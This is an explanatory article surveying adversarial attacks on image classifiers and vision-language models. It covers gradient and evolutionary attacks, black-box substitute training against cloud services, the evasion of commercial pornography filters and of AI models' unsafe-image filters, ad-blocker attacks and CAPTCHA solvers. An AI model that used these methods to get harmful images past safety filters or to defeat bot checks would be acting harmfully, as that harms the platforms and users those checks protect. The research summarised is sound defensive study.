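In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, a deep network from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with about 60% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each input, it answered "gibbon" with 99% confidence, though the two pictures look the same. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's post for the data science site KDnuggets, explains that he altered the high-precision numbers that go into the network, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. Saving the altered panda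 as an ordinary image file to upload it would therefore have removed the alteration.

The other experiments used larger changes. On MNIST, ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. People can see a change of that size, but they can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a change of 0.1 led to an error rate of 87%.

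### Does the linear explanation hold?

The linear account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and any large enough change in roughly the right direction will fool the network. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that misleads one should mislead another.

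Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving examples made against the maxout network to two simpler classifiers. When the linear classifier also misclassified an example, its output was the same wrong digit as the maxout network's 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned pattern. The researchers acknowledged that linear behaviour did not explain every shared mistake.

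*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "generally accepted" and proposed a rival. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's main assumption. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so the boundaries between the pieces can be computed. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

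This refutes the strict version of the claim. The weaker version, that many small changes can add up to a large one, requires only that a network be roughly linear, and the measurements don't refute it. The success of the fast gradient sign method doesn't prove the theory behind it either, since a step along the gradient can also increase the loss when the function is curved.

### Training on adversarial examples

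An attack that took little computation also made a new defence practical. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples as the network trains and teach it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on normal and altered images equally, and kept generating new examples as the network's parameters changed. The error rate of a maxout network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

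When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so a stronger attack might well have fooled it more often. Training on random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86% and 90%. Combining twelve networks was no better, with an error rate of 91%.

The radial basis function network got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, so a website could have sent those images to a human reviewer. However, such networks did not generalise well, and attempts to build deep versions produced models that were hard to train.

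### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), first posted in December 2014, presented images that no person would recognise as anything. Slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, describe this as the reverse of the earlier problem, in which Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the largest change that would keep the label the same.

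They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images by trial and error. It keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these at random, changes the copy randomly and submits it to the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence score for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. The search needs only the network's scores, so it would also work as a black-box attack on a network that reveals them.

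They tried two ways of representing an image:

- In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, and the algorithm changes them independently. The results look like television static.
- In the pattern-producing encoding, a small network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. It combines simple functions, such as a sine wave for repetition and a bell curve for symmetry. One random change can alter the whole picture, and the results look like abstract designs.

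Both encodings easily fooled LeNet, a network trained on MNIST digits. With the direct encoding, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. Images made with the pattern-producing encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A website that required enough confidence to keep out the patterned images would therefore also have rejected most genuine photographs.

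The patterned images often contain a fragment of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange on blue. To label an image correctly, AlexNet only had to find features that distinguish one class from the other 999, and such features can occur without the rest of the object. Many images repeat the same element, and removing some copies usually lowered AlexNet's confidence a little.

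Goodfellow and colleagues thought that evolutionary algorithms were not needed to produce fooling images. They gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, and it classified 98% of them as some digit with more than 50% confidence. But noise gives an attacker little control over the label. The network labelled nearly half of the misclassified images as fives and none as eights. The researchers had a quick method for producing images that a network would assign to a chosen class on CIFAR-10, but accepted that it might work less well with more classes, so evolutionary algorithms may still have been useful on ImageNet.

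### Transfer and retraining

Fooling images also transferred between networks, though not very reliably. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1%. Two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters agreed on 64.4% of images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%.

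Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with an added class for fooling images. This failed on MNIST. They repeated the cycle until they had a fifteenth network. By then, about a quarter of the training images belonged to the new class, but the evolutionary algorithm still produced images that the network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%.

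On ImageNet, retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. It worked only because the training set included 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as a normal class contained. The retrained network also assigned the fooling class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve art with the same encoding. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style, which would not necessarily help against fooling images made in another way.

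### Which image suits which misuse

Slightly altering an image suits someone who wants a filter to miss what it shows. For example, if a marketplace blocks advertisements for handguns, a seller needs a photograph that the classifier labels as harmless but in which buyers can still clearly recognise the gun. This is a false negative, and a fooling image cannot achieve it because buyers would see only static or stripes.

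An attacker can use a fooling image to cause a false positive, in which a classifier reports something that is not there. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a web page could use a background pattern to make a search engine misjudge its topic. Visitors would probably ignore the pattern, and the attacker does not need them to recognise anything in it.

The match is not exact, since a small change can also get a rival's harmless photograph blocked, and the altered image would look much less suspicious than static. The two kinds of image also need different defences. A website can reject static with little harm, because few honest users upload it. Goodfellow argued that refusing to classify adversarial examples is unsatisfactory, because a spammer would still gain by producing messages that the filter could not classify.

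### Fooling images against current models

Both weaknesses remain. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design common in current AI models. They also tested a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value at a time and keeps the changes that raise the confidence. The table gives the median confidence for each method.

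| Network | Patterns, original search | Static, original search | Static, longer search | Changes to a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first two figures for AlexNet are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%. Its apparent resistance to static in 2014 seems to have been mostly the result of too short a search, because about six times as many attempts brought the median to 99.9%. The newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool with static. The simple search needed to change less than 4% of the black image.

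Retraining helped less than it had in 2014. With patterned images, the median for AlexNet fell only from 91% to 84%, perhaps because the training procedure differed. Retraining almost stopped static from fooling ResNet-50, but the simple search still reached 99.7% when it had three times as many attempts.

Many websites now use encoders, models that turn an image into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other images or with text. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) scattered a few hundred coloured dots over a white image so that an encoder would match it to a chosen description. OpenCLIP, a widely used open encoder, ranked the intended description first out of 1,000 in 94% of cases. An attacker might use such images to plant false results in an image search.

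In the same experiments, images made for OpenCLIP almost never worked on the encoder DINOv3 or even on a different version of OpenCLIP. Mild JPEG compression or slight cropping also ruined most of them, and websites often do both to uploads. This kind of attack is therefore mainly a danger to websites whose encoder the attacker can test and whose software leaves the image unchanged.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found the same lack of transfer using a different method. He altered images so heavily that people could no longer identify them, but the attacked network still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence. A second network also kept the label for about 97% of the altered MNIST digits, but for only 10% of the altered ImageNet photographs. Detectors that rely on confidence scores caught none of the altered images. A detector that compared the network's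 internal features with those of normal images caught all of them, until the attacker took that detector into account.

### Small changes against current models

Adversarial training has made classifiers more resistant to small changes, but attacks still often succeed. Eleven of the robust ImageNet classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) labelled 70% to 79% of unaltered photographs correctly. Under a standard set of strong attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, their accuracy fell to between 39% and 54%.

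Robustness also lowers accuracy on normal images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that even the most robust classifiers were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than a typical ordinary one. The operators of a website that receives a million normal uploads for every adversarial one may reasonably decide that this loss is too large.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are also vulnerable. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, an open model, with full access to its parameters. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was present. With changes of at most 4/255, they achieved complete replacement for 38% of image pairs, and the model at least confirmed the false object for 81%. On video, a change of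 a single brightness step achieved complete replacement in 36% of cases. They did not require the altered images to work on other models or survive compression, so these figures measure the model's sensitivity more than the danger to websites.

Developers of commercial models keep the parameters secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from other models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images using only open encoders and tested them on ten commercial models. They counted an attack as successful when a model's description of the altered photograph resembled its description of a different picture they had chosen. With changes of up to 16/255, the attacks succeeded 77% of the time on average, with rates of 77% for GPT-5.4, 82% for Claude 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3.1. The developers of these three models have since released newer ones, which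 may respond differently.

Smaller changes transferred less well, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with digits. The attack's average success rate on six of the models was 81% with a limit of 16/255 and 48% with a limit of 8/255. The larger limit is about 6% of the brightness range, and people may notice changes of that size in smooth areas such as sky. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning.

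Nie and colleagues also tested models as content filters for unsafe pictures. GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the unsafe pictures before alteration and 9% afterward. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 66% to 1%. The explanations for the wrong answers often described something harmless, such as people walking past a wall.

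## The warning that web systems were exposed, and what attackers did

The drop in GPT-5.5's detection of unsafe pictures from 76% to 9% is the kind of failure that people began warning about in 2014. The early warnings about websites concerned image search, safe-search filters and face recognition. Attackers later got forbidden pictures past image filters. Researchers who checked more than four million pictures from Chinese social media in 2018 found pictures disguised with heavy noise, stickers and rotation. They found none that had passed the filters through the nearly invisible changes Szegedy and colleagues had discovered.

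### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

One of the first public discussions of adversarial examples was about cars. In *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, posted on the technology site Slashdot, mikejuk (2014) asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for clear road. Some readers were not worried, because a car's camera takes a stream of pictures and the next frame would probably correct the mistake. But a website's filter usually checks an uploaded picture only once, and the uploader controls every pixel.

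In its June 2014 article *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, KDnuggets asked readers to imagine the same blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking systems.

Nguyen and colleagues were more specific in December. Besides the background pattern that could mislead a search engine, they imagined someone defeating a security camera by presenting white noise in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice. They thought this would be especially harmful because people nearby might not notice the attack. They also mentioned driverless cars, but did not describe an attack on one.

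The following month, Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures* (2015), a reprint from Wired, suggested that pornography could easily slip past safe-search filters if a string of pixels was enough to make an algorithm see a furry animal. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the fooling images, told the magazine that face recognition used "exactly the same" technology and had the same problem. The article added its own speculation, such as a 3-D printed nose that makes a computer mistake its wearer for someone else.

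Steele (2015) attributes the safe-search warning to Jason Yosinski, one of the researchers, in *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, which Cornell University released on 23 March. Yosinski noted that malicious web pages might include fake images to fool image search engines or get past safe-search filters. He also thought that a face recognition system might accept an abstract image as an authorised visitor. Fred Schneider, a computer security expert who had not worked on the study, said that attackers might get automated systems to give "carefully crafted wrong answers to certain questions". His examples included a system that chooses which advertisements to show on Facebook and one that helps an intelligence agency decide whether an activity is suspicious.

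The warnings about image search and face recognition fit the experiments fairly well, because in both cases the attacker wants the system to report something that is not there. The safe-search warning fits less well, because getting pornography past a filter takes a slightly altered photograph, not a fooling image. Yosinski's version of the attack might still work against a filter that judges a page by all its pictures together, since a few patterns that the software classifies as furry animals could make the page seem harmless.

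These were also predictions about systems the researchers had not tested. They had evolved their images against AlexNet and LeNet, whose scores they could read after every attempt. On NVIDIA's developer site, they described one informal trial outside the laboratory, in which a colleague, Dileep George, pointed a phone's image recognition app at a laptop displaying the fooling images. The app was fooled too, although nobody had made the images for it and the phone's camera captured them at an angle and in different light.

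### CAPTCHAs in the early warnings

The warnings in these texts are about filters, search and identification. None of them mentions CAPTCHAs, though somebody may have argued at the time that misclassification would help bots get past them.

Face recognition is the closest comparison to a CAPTCHA, because both decide whether to let a visitor in. Yosinski's warning about face recognition doesn't automatically apply to CAPTCHAs, though, because an impostor benefits when the face recognition system makes a mistake, while a bot that mistook yellow and black stripes for a school bus would fail the CAPTCHA. Inferring from the fooling images that CAPTCHAs were in danger would have required a further argument, for example that the website's answer key came from a classifier with the same weakness.

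### Lipton's objection

In KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego, disputed many readers' assumption that attackers could use these results straight away. He thought the adversarial case was "definitely worth thinking about", but pointed out that optimising an image for misclassification "requires access to the model". A spammer can learn which emails Google's filter flags by sending them, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter itself. Someone doctoring a photograph precisely enough to fool face detection software would also need the network behind it.

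Lipton also thought that the press had blamed deep learning for a problem that simpler models share. An attacker could mislead a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, by setting one of its thousands of inputs to an extreme value. He found the fooling images even less surprising. Recognisable pictures are a tiny part of all possible pictures, so a search that can produce any unrecognisable picture has a vast number to choose from.

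His objection about access fairly described how Szegedy and colleagues had worked, since they calculated their changes from the network's own parameters. It applies less well to the fooling images, because the evolutionary search needed only the network's scores. The spammer in his own example also has useful information, since a spammer who learns which emails the filter flags can test any message by sending it.

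Goodfellow replied on the same site, listing several myths about adversarial examples, including the idea that an attacker needs access to the model. An attacker could train a separate model for the same task, make adversarial examples against it and use them on the inaccessible model. In early 2015 the evidence for this came from researchers' own networks, such as the small digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues. To train the separate model, the attacker would need a large set of labelled examples, which can be expensive to collect.

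### Training a substitute on a service's own answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Goodfellow, Jha and colleagues (2016) removed the need for a large set of labelled examples by having the target classifier label the images. They assumed the attacker could submit an image to a remote classifier and receive a label without a confidence score, but did not know how the classifier worked.

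The attacker starts with a few images of the right general kind and asks the remote classifier to label them. These images and labels are enough to train a first, poor substitute. The attacker then uses the substitute to choose what to ask next. For each image x, with the remote label k, the new image is

x + λ · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> F<sub>k</sub>(x))

Here F<sub>k</sub>(x) is the substitute's score for label k, and λ sets the step size. The gradient shows which pixel changes would affect that score most, so the new images are shifted in the directions most likely to change the label. The attacker has these images labelled too, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. Finally, the attacker makes adversarial examples against the substitute, for instance using the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the remote classifier.

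The choice of questions matters because each round doubles the number of images, so a hundred become 6,400 after six rounds. An attacker who asks too many questions may run up a bill or attract attention. Substitutes trained on random noise, which would have been simpler to use, learned nothing useful.

Papernot and colleagues first tried the method on MetaMind, a company that let customers upload data and trained a deep network for them. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had a classifier that got about 95% of digits right. They then trained a substitute, starting with 150 other MNIST digits, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with it. They trained another substitute starting with 100 digits they had drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial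 examples made with it. An inaccurate substitute can work because it only has to resemble the target in how its answers change.

They repeated the experiment on services from Amazon and Google, whose models classified about 92% of unaltered digits correctly. The table gives the share of adversarial digits each model misclassified, for two types of substitute. For the last row, the researchers selected a random sample of images for further queries and periodically reversed the direction of the step.

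| Labels requested | Amazon, deep network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

This answers Lipton's objection in principle. His spammer already receives the labels that the method needs, and 800 test messages are few for someone who sends millions. But Google's spam filter may not have been open to this attack, since a filter that also uses information about the sender might block the account long before the 800th message.

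The experiments were also easier in some respects than an attack on a website's filter. Companies had trained the three classifiers on the researchers' own data, for the researchers' own accounts, so the experiments did not fool any of the companies' existing products. The images were handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and each pixel could change by 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range. People can still read such digits, but they can easily see that the images have been altered. At the same setting, 64% to 69% of altered colour pictures of traffic signs transferred to a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves.

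The paper is less encouraging about defences that hide information. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network so that tiny changes to an image barely affect its output, which leaves an attacker with no useful gradient. This stopped the fast gradient sign method when the researchers applied the method directly to the protected network, but the attack succeeded again when they used a substitute network with normal gradients.

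Adversarial training gave a similar result when the training changes were small. When a network was trained on changes of 0.15, the direct attack with changes of 0.3 succeeded only 10% of the time, while the attack through a substitute succeeded 39% of the time. Even an attacker with full access to the network would have done better to build a substitute. Training on changes of 0.3 reduced the substitute attack's success rate to 1.3%, so the defence worked against this attack once the training changes were as large as the attacker's.

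### Attacks on services in commercial use

LabSix, a student-run research group at MIT, went further in 2017 by attacking Google Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google sold to developers. The service labels objects in pictures and flags explicit content. Google had trained the model on its own data, and outsiders saw only ten labels per picture, with scores that were hard to interpret.

IEEE Spectrum reported that the group dealt with this by submitting many versions of a picture, each with random changes to large groups of pixels, and using the answers to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the result. In effect, they estimated the gradient from outside the system. They could then push the label towards "dog" while adjusting the colours until the picture looked to people like a pair of skiers. The approach could be up to 1,000 times as fast as other black-box attacks.

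Attackers who lacked access therefore had another option besides using a substitute. However, LabSix's demonstration made a system label skiers as a dog, and did not show that a forbidden picture could get onto a website. Logan Engstrom, one of the students, told the magazine that there had been no "notable incidents yet", but considered the attack a real concern because companies were already using such systems.

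Other researchers tested the filters themselves. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports tests of commercial detectors of pornographic images, including those of Microsoft's Azure, Amazon and Google. Ordinary random noise caused errors in all three. Azure's detector was the weakest against an attack that concentrated on the main subject of the picture, and it passed 54% of the altered images. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reported similar weaknesses in cloud services that classify images more generally. These results matter because many websites buy their filters from such companies instead of building their own. They also suggest that attackers often did not need the more sophisticated methods.

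Vision-language models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on commercial models that edit pictures. The attack altered each of 10 sexually explicit pictures in ten ways, so that a model would match it to a picture of a doll or a teddy bear. The models' filters, which are meant to reject explicit pictures, accepted most of the editing requests for the resulting 100 images. The paper also shows that an attacker can get commercial models to identify a public figure in a photograph as a different person of the attacker's choice. A rule that protects particular people from fake or degrading pictures fails if the model misidentifies the person in the photograph.

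### Altered pictures on Chinese social media

In all of these tests, researchers made the images. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for images made by people trying to get them past a filter. They studied advertisements that use pornographic pictures to promote sex apps, gambling sites, counterfeit goods and the like. Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and the microblogging site Sina Weibo both prohibit such pictures, so advertisers disguise them.

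Between March and August 2018 the researchers collected 4,042,698 images from the two sites, and they kept revisiting new posts to catch pictures before anyone deleted them. Their program, Malèna, first selected images that contained text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell people how to reach the seller. It then found the people in each image and checked each person separately for explicit content. Checking them separately works because an advertiser cannot disguise the whole picture without losing the viewer's interest. On a test set of 500 images, 91% of the images Malèna reported were disguised advertisements, and it found 85% of the disguised advertisements in the set.

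The last step was to submit the suspicious images to four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keep those that at least one of them missed. This left 4,353 images, about one in 930 of those collected. Of these, 35.6% evaded all four detectors, and no detector caught more than 40%.

Those figures make the detectors look worse than they were. The sample excluded altered pictures that all four detectors caught, so it contains only those that advertisers got past at least one detector, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a disguise fails. It does show that people were altering many pictures in ways that defeated commercial filters.

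The table shows how they did it. Many pictures combined several methods, and 816 used at least three.

| Alteration | Share of the pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture, for example with stickers | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent layers | 1.0% |

Anyone can do these things with ordinary image software, and the changes are easy to see. The researchers also searched the pictures for high-quality ones that had passed all four detectors, since these might have been adversarial examples in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues. They found none, even when they included images without advertising.

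Earlier experiments had shown that random noise damages a classifier far less than an adversarial change of the same size, so an attacker has good reason to calculate the change if it must be invisible. These advertisers could simply use more noise, because their customers did not mind a speckled or tilted picture. When Yuan and colleagues applied five of the methods to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, the Google and Yahoo detectors both became much less reliable. In Yahoo's network, whose design is public, the alterations spoiled the outlines that the first layer is supposed to extract.

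The advertisers seem to have put more effort into distribution. The researchers counted 3,552 accounts that had posted such pictures, 1,676 of them hijacked from ordinary users. One picture appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users. Some advertisers took a competitor's picture and replaced the contact details with their own. If a disguised picture can be reused thousands of times, optimising each one gains little, and finding enough accounts is probably the bigger problem. The pattern resembles the image spam of the 2000s, which also relied on speckles and wavy letters that readers would tolerate.

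This evidence comes from two Chinese sites in one year. Malèna would have missed an advertiser who disguised every part of the picture well, and the study did not cover people with a different reason to evade a filter, such as weapons sellers on a marketplace where buyers want a clear photograph. Still, the researchers looked for invisible alterations where attackers had an obvious motive, and found none.

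### Ad blockers, where an attacker has the model

Most ad blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses and the page's code, so publishers keep changing the code to get past them. Facebook, for instance, has repeatedly disguised the code behind its "Sponsored" label without changing how the label looks to users. Developers therefore began to design perceptual ad blockers, which examine what appears on the screen. Adblock Plus had a project called Sentinel that looked for advertisements in screenshots, and another program, Percival, classified images as the browser displayed them.

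Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, argued that this would only move the contest from code to images, where the ad blocker was likely to lose. Lipton's objection does not help the ad blocker. The classifier runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and take its time preparing an attack, while the ad blocker has to decide almost instantly. The network also needs to keep its changes small, because it has to deliver a particular customer's advertisement, rather than try random pictures until one gets through, and does not want readers to see a distorted page. Few attackers in other studies face all of these constraints.

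The researchers attacked seven visual classifiers, using material from ten major news websites. Against the neural networks, they never needed to change a pixel of an advertisement or page by more than about 4/255. They evaded six of the classifiers 100% of the time. The seventh, which examined whole screenshots, failed in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on who controlled the altered content. One attack on it used a single pattern, 99% transparent, that a publisher could lay over any page without calculating a new change for each advertisement.

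They also made the screenshot classifier report advertisements that were not there. In one demonstration, a Facebook user uploads an altered picture, and the ad blocker hides another person's harmless post next to it. An attacker could use this kind of false positive to hide a rival's post without having access to it. The victim cannot see what happened, because the post disappears only for people who use the ad blocker.

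These are laboratory results, despite the realistic setting. Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel, so Tramèr and colleagues trained an imitation of it. The test sets were small, with 39 advertisements in frames and 30 in screenshots. One network missed 21 of the 39 before anyone attacked it, so an advertiser could have relied on its ordinary mistakes. The researchers saw real companies change the code of their pages. That still worked against the ad blockers people actually had, so Facebook had little reason to start altering pixels.

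### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers from universities and industry and could not identify a real attacker who calculated gradients to evade a machine learning system. They made this point the title of a paper in 2022.

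Some of the reasons are specific to certain kinds of defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that watches a network's traffic for intruders. An outsider cannot see the gradients of such a system and has no convenient way to query it. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot freely change one without affecting others. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues as having found no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection, and argues that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are the most practical attack.

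Image filters lack most of these protections. An attacker can change any pixel, and a website reveals something about its filter each time it accepts or rejects an upload. Companies that sell image filters will also classify pictures for a fee, as LabSix and others found. If people attacking image filters also don't use gradients, the more likely explanation is that easier methods work. Yuan and colleagues found that such methods do work, so attackers could switch to others if filters became able to handle noise and rotation.

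An attacker can also search methodically without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility of an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means trying random changes and observing the effect. The procedure could be the same as in a gradient-based attack, except that each round would test random changes and keep the best. This would normally take more attempts, but it requires only the detector's output. A spammer who sends ten versions of a picture and reuses the one that gets through is already doing a crude form of this.

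Investigators would have trouble spotting a more careful version. A pornographic picture with a calculated, invisible change looks like any other that a filter missed, and without the original, investigators have nothing to compare it with. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against widespread abuse, which would leave thousands of examples, than against use by a few skilled attackers, who have a reason to avoid visible changes.

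People who run filters have a fairly clear reason to add rotated pictures to their training data before they defend against gradient-based attacks. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the detectors they tested had seen too few rotated pictures in training. Adding them takes little effort and counters a tactic that advertisers were already using. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that most protections against gradient-based attacks in intrusion detection take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. Adversarial training also has a drawback for image filters, because it makes them less accurate on normal pictures.

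## Deep networks and vision-language models that solve CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs weakened mainly because classifiers became more accurate, whereas image filters are vulnerable because attackers can make classifiers err. Ian Goodfellow worked on both problems. A year before he and his colleagues published the fast gradient sign method, he helped build a network at Google that read house numbers in photographs. The same design could also read CAPTCHAs.

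### Google's street-number reader

Google wanted the house numbers in its Street View photographs so that its maps could place addresses accurately. Programs for this job usually worked in three stages, finding the number, cutting it into digits and identifying each digit. Decaptcha also split text into characters before identifying them, and it failed on reCAPTCHA because it could not separate the letters. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues replaced all three stages with one deep network in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013).

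The network passes the whole picture through up to eleven hidden layers and then estimates how many characters there are, which comes first, which comes second, and so on. Let X be the picture and s a possible reading with n characters. The network gives that reading the probability

P(s | X) = P(L = n | X) · P(S<sub>1</sub> = s<sub>1</sub> | X) · … · P(S<sub>n</sub> = s<sub>n</sub> | X)

Here L is the length and S<sub>i</sub> is the character in position i. The network outputs the most probable reading. In the paper's example, the number on the wall is 175 and the edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit. The network assigns a probability of 90% to a length of three and 90% to each correct digit, so the probability of "175" is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. The best four-digit reading, "1751", has a probability of 1.3%.

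On a public collection of house numbers, the network read 96.03% of complete numbers correctly, compared with about 98% for human operators. Google could match the operators' accuracy by setting aside the roughly 4% of pictures on which the network was least confident.

The researchers also trained a similar network on millions of images from reCAPTCHA's hardest category and tested it on 100,000 others. It read 99.8% of the words correctly, including upper and lower case. Touching letters had protected reCAPTCHA for years, but they did not stop this network, which read each word without a separate step to split it into letters. The researchers thought the early layers learned to locate and separate the characters so that the later layers could identify them. Their tests on house numbers fit this explanation, since shallower networks did worse even with more parameters.

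Google had an advantage over an outside attacker because it generated the words and so had the right answer to every training image. An outsider would have to label the images, but at $1 per thousand, the lowest price Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010, a million labels would cost only $1,000, though more than a tenth might be wrong.

### How Google responded

Google publicised the result in April 2014. New Atlas quotes Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager and one of the researchers, as writing that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough". Goodfellow and colleagues argued, however, that reCAPTCHA as a whole was no less effective than before, because it already judged visitors by many other cues and used the distorted text mostly to get them to interact with the page.

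That may well have been true, but the paper does not measure how many bots reCAPTCHA stopped. All five researchers worked on Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams, so they were assessing their employer's product.

A reader who commented on Google's *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* (2014) claimed to pass reCAPTCHA about 90% of the time, and noted that a computer might now have a better chance. That would defeat the test, since a CAPTCHA only works while people do better at it than programs.

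### One solver for many text schemes

Attackers could also do without millions of training images. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) described a solver that learned each text CAPTCHA scheme from fewer than 1,000 examples and ran on a laptop.

The solver still cuts words into pieces, but it uses the upper and lower outlines of the word to propose many possible cuts, and scores how closely each resulting piece resembles a known character. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the different ways of cutting the word, giving more weight to those that produce clear letters. A bad cut usually does little harm, because the pieces it produces don't look like any letter. During training, a person looked at some of the misread pieces and labeled each as a real letter or the result of a bad cut.

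The solver took 246 seconds on a four-letter CAPTCHA from the Chinese search company Baidu when it considered every cut. Dropping the improbable cuts reduced this to 3.9 seconds and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The table compares the solver's best results with Decaptcha's.

| Scheme | Decaptcha, 2011 | New solver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | 43% | 51.4% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.1% |
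| Baidu | 5% | 38.7% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.3% |
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 22.7% |
| Yahoo | – | 5.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for reCAPTCHA, 33.34%, which does not match its results. Even the 5.3% for Yahoo is well above the 1% at which these researchers count a scheme as broken. Other researchers' solver, built specifically for reCAPTCHA, did better on it (40.4%) but could not read CNN's CAPTCHA.

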